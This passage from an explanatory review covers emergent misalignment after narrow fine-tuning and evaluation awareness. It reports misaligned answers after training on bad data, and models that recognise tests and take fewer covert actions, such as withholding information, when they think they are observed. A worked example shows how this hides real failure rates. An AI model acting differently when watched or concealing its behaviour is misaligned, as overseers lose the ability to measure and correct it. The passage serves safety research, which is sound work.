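When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on medical data instead of code, the correlation with size was even stronger, at 0.90. But smaller models can show the effect too, depending on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but never after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a rate of 18% for an eight-billion-parameter model that had learned to give risky financial advice. Five other combinations of model and data in the same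 paper showed almost no effect, probably because ordinary conversations had been mixed into the training data.

The measured rate also depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score that counts as misaligned, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A model may also give bad answers only because it has become less capable. The paper's test has 3,202 items, measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and leaves out items on the topic of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect, which is strong evidence that the bad answers in the training data cause it.

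*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Together, these studies show that the effect is real but irregular. Without running the experiment, nobody can yet reliably predict which combinations of model and data will produce it.

### Explanations and remedies

Domingues and colleagues describe three types of explanation. The first is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature of a model's internal activity that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing this feature made the original model's answers misaligned. The second is that the model picks up the intent implied by the training data, as the classroom control suggested. The third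 concerns the training process itself. The evidence for each comes from different models and data, so the three have not been compared directly.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This can help predict which questions will be affected if fine-tuning has an effect, but not whether it will have one.

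Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping before it appeared kept an average of 93% of the task performance. This precaution depends on testing for misalignment at each stage, and finding no significant effect does not prove there is none. The early version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

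Other remedies can have the same weakness. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work on three mitigations that reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. The remaining misalignment appeared only with certain prompts, including harmless ones, so a model treated this way can pass a standard test and still fail in use.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The rare-failure limit and Jones and colleagues' forecasts both assume that a system behaves in use as it does in tests. This assumption fails if the system can tell tests from use and behaves differently depending on which it detects. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness.

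In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied how often models mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). During one experimental OpenAI training run, the share of test cases with such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers changed the reasoning, models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding important information, when it mentioned a test than when it did not. Later that month, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that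 the model had mentioned being tested in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits.

These percentages are not comparable because the tests differed. They are also based only on what a model writes down. A model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, or mention a test without behaving any differently.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of cases that don't look like tests and never fails in cases that do. If it recognises 90% of test cases as tests, 10,000 trials will contain about ten failures, and the measured rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. If it recognises every test case, it won't fail in any number of trials, and the limit of 3/n will be wrong. A larger test of the same kind doesn't help. Researchers have to make the test look more like real use, for instance by replaying past user requests, or monitor the system while people use it.

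### Which predictions hold up

| Prediction | Evidence behind it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on similar data | Fresh test set | The source of the data changes, or the test set influenced the choice of model |
| Upper limit on a failure never seen in testing | n independent trials without a failure | Trials repeat the same few cases, or the model behaves differently in tests |
| Worst case among many more prompts | Jones and colleagues' forecasts, over up to three orders of magnitude | Users change their prompts, or the test is too small to show the trend among the worst prompts |
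| Accuracy at a new hospital | Outside studies of Epic's models and of 86 imaging algorithms | The hospital has different patients, or defines the condition differently |
| Loss of a larger language model | Scaling laws fitted to smaller models | The training data or method changes |
| Score on one task | Trends from smaller models, with an average error of 18 points in Owen's study | The task needs many correct steps, or the trend reverses |
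| Side effects of narrow fine-tuning | Experiments on similar models and data | The model, data or random seed differs, or the tests miss the behaviour that changed |
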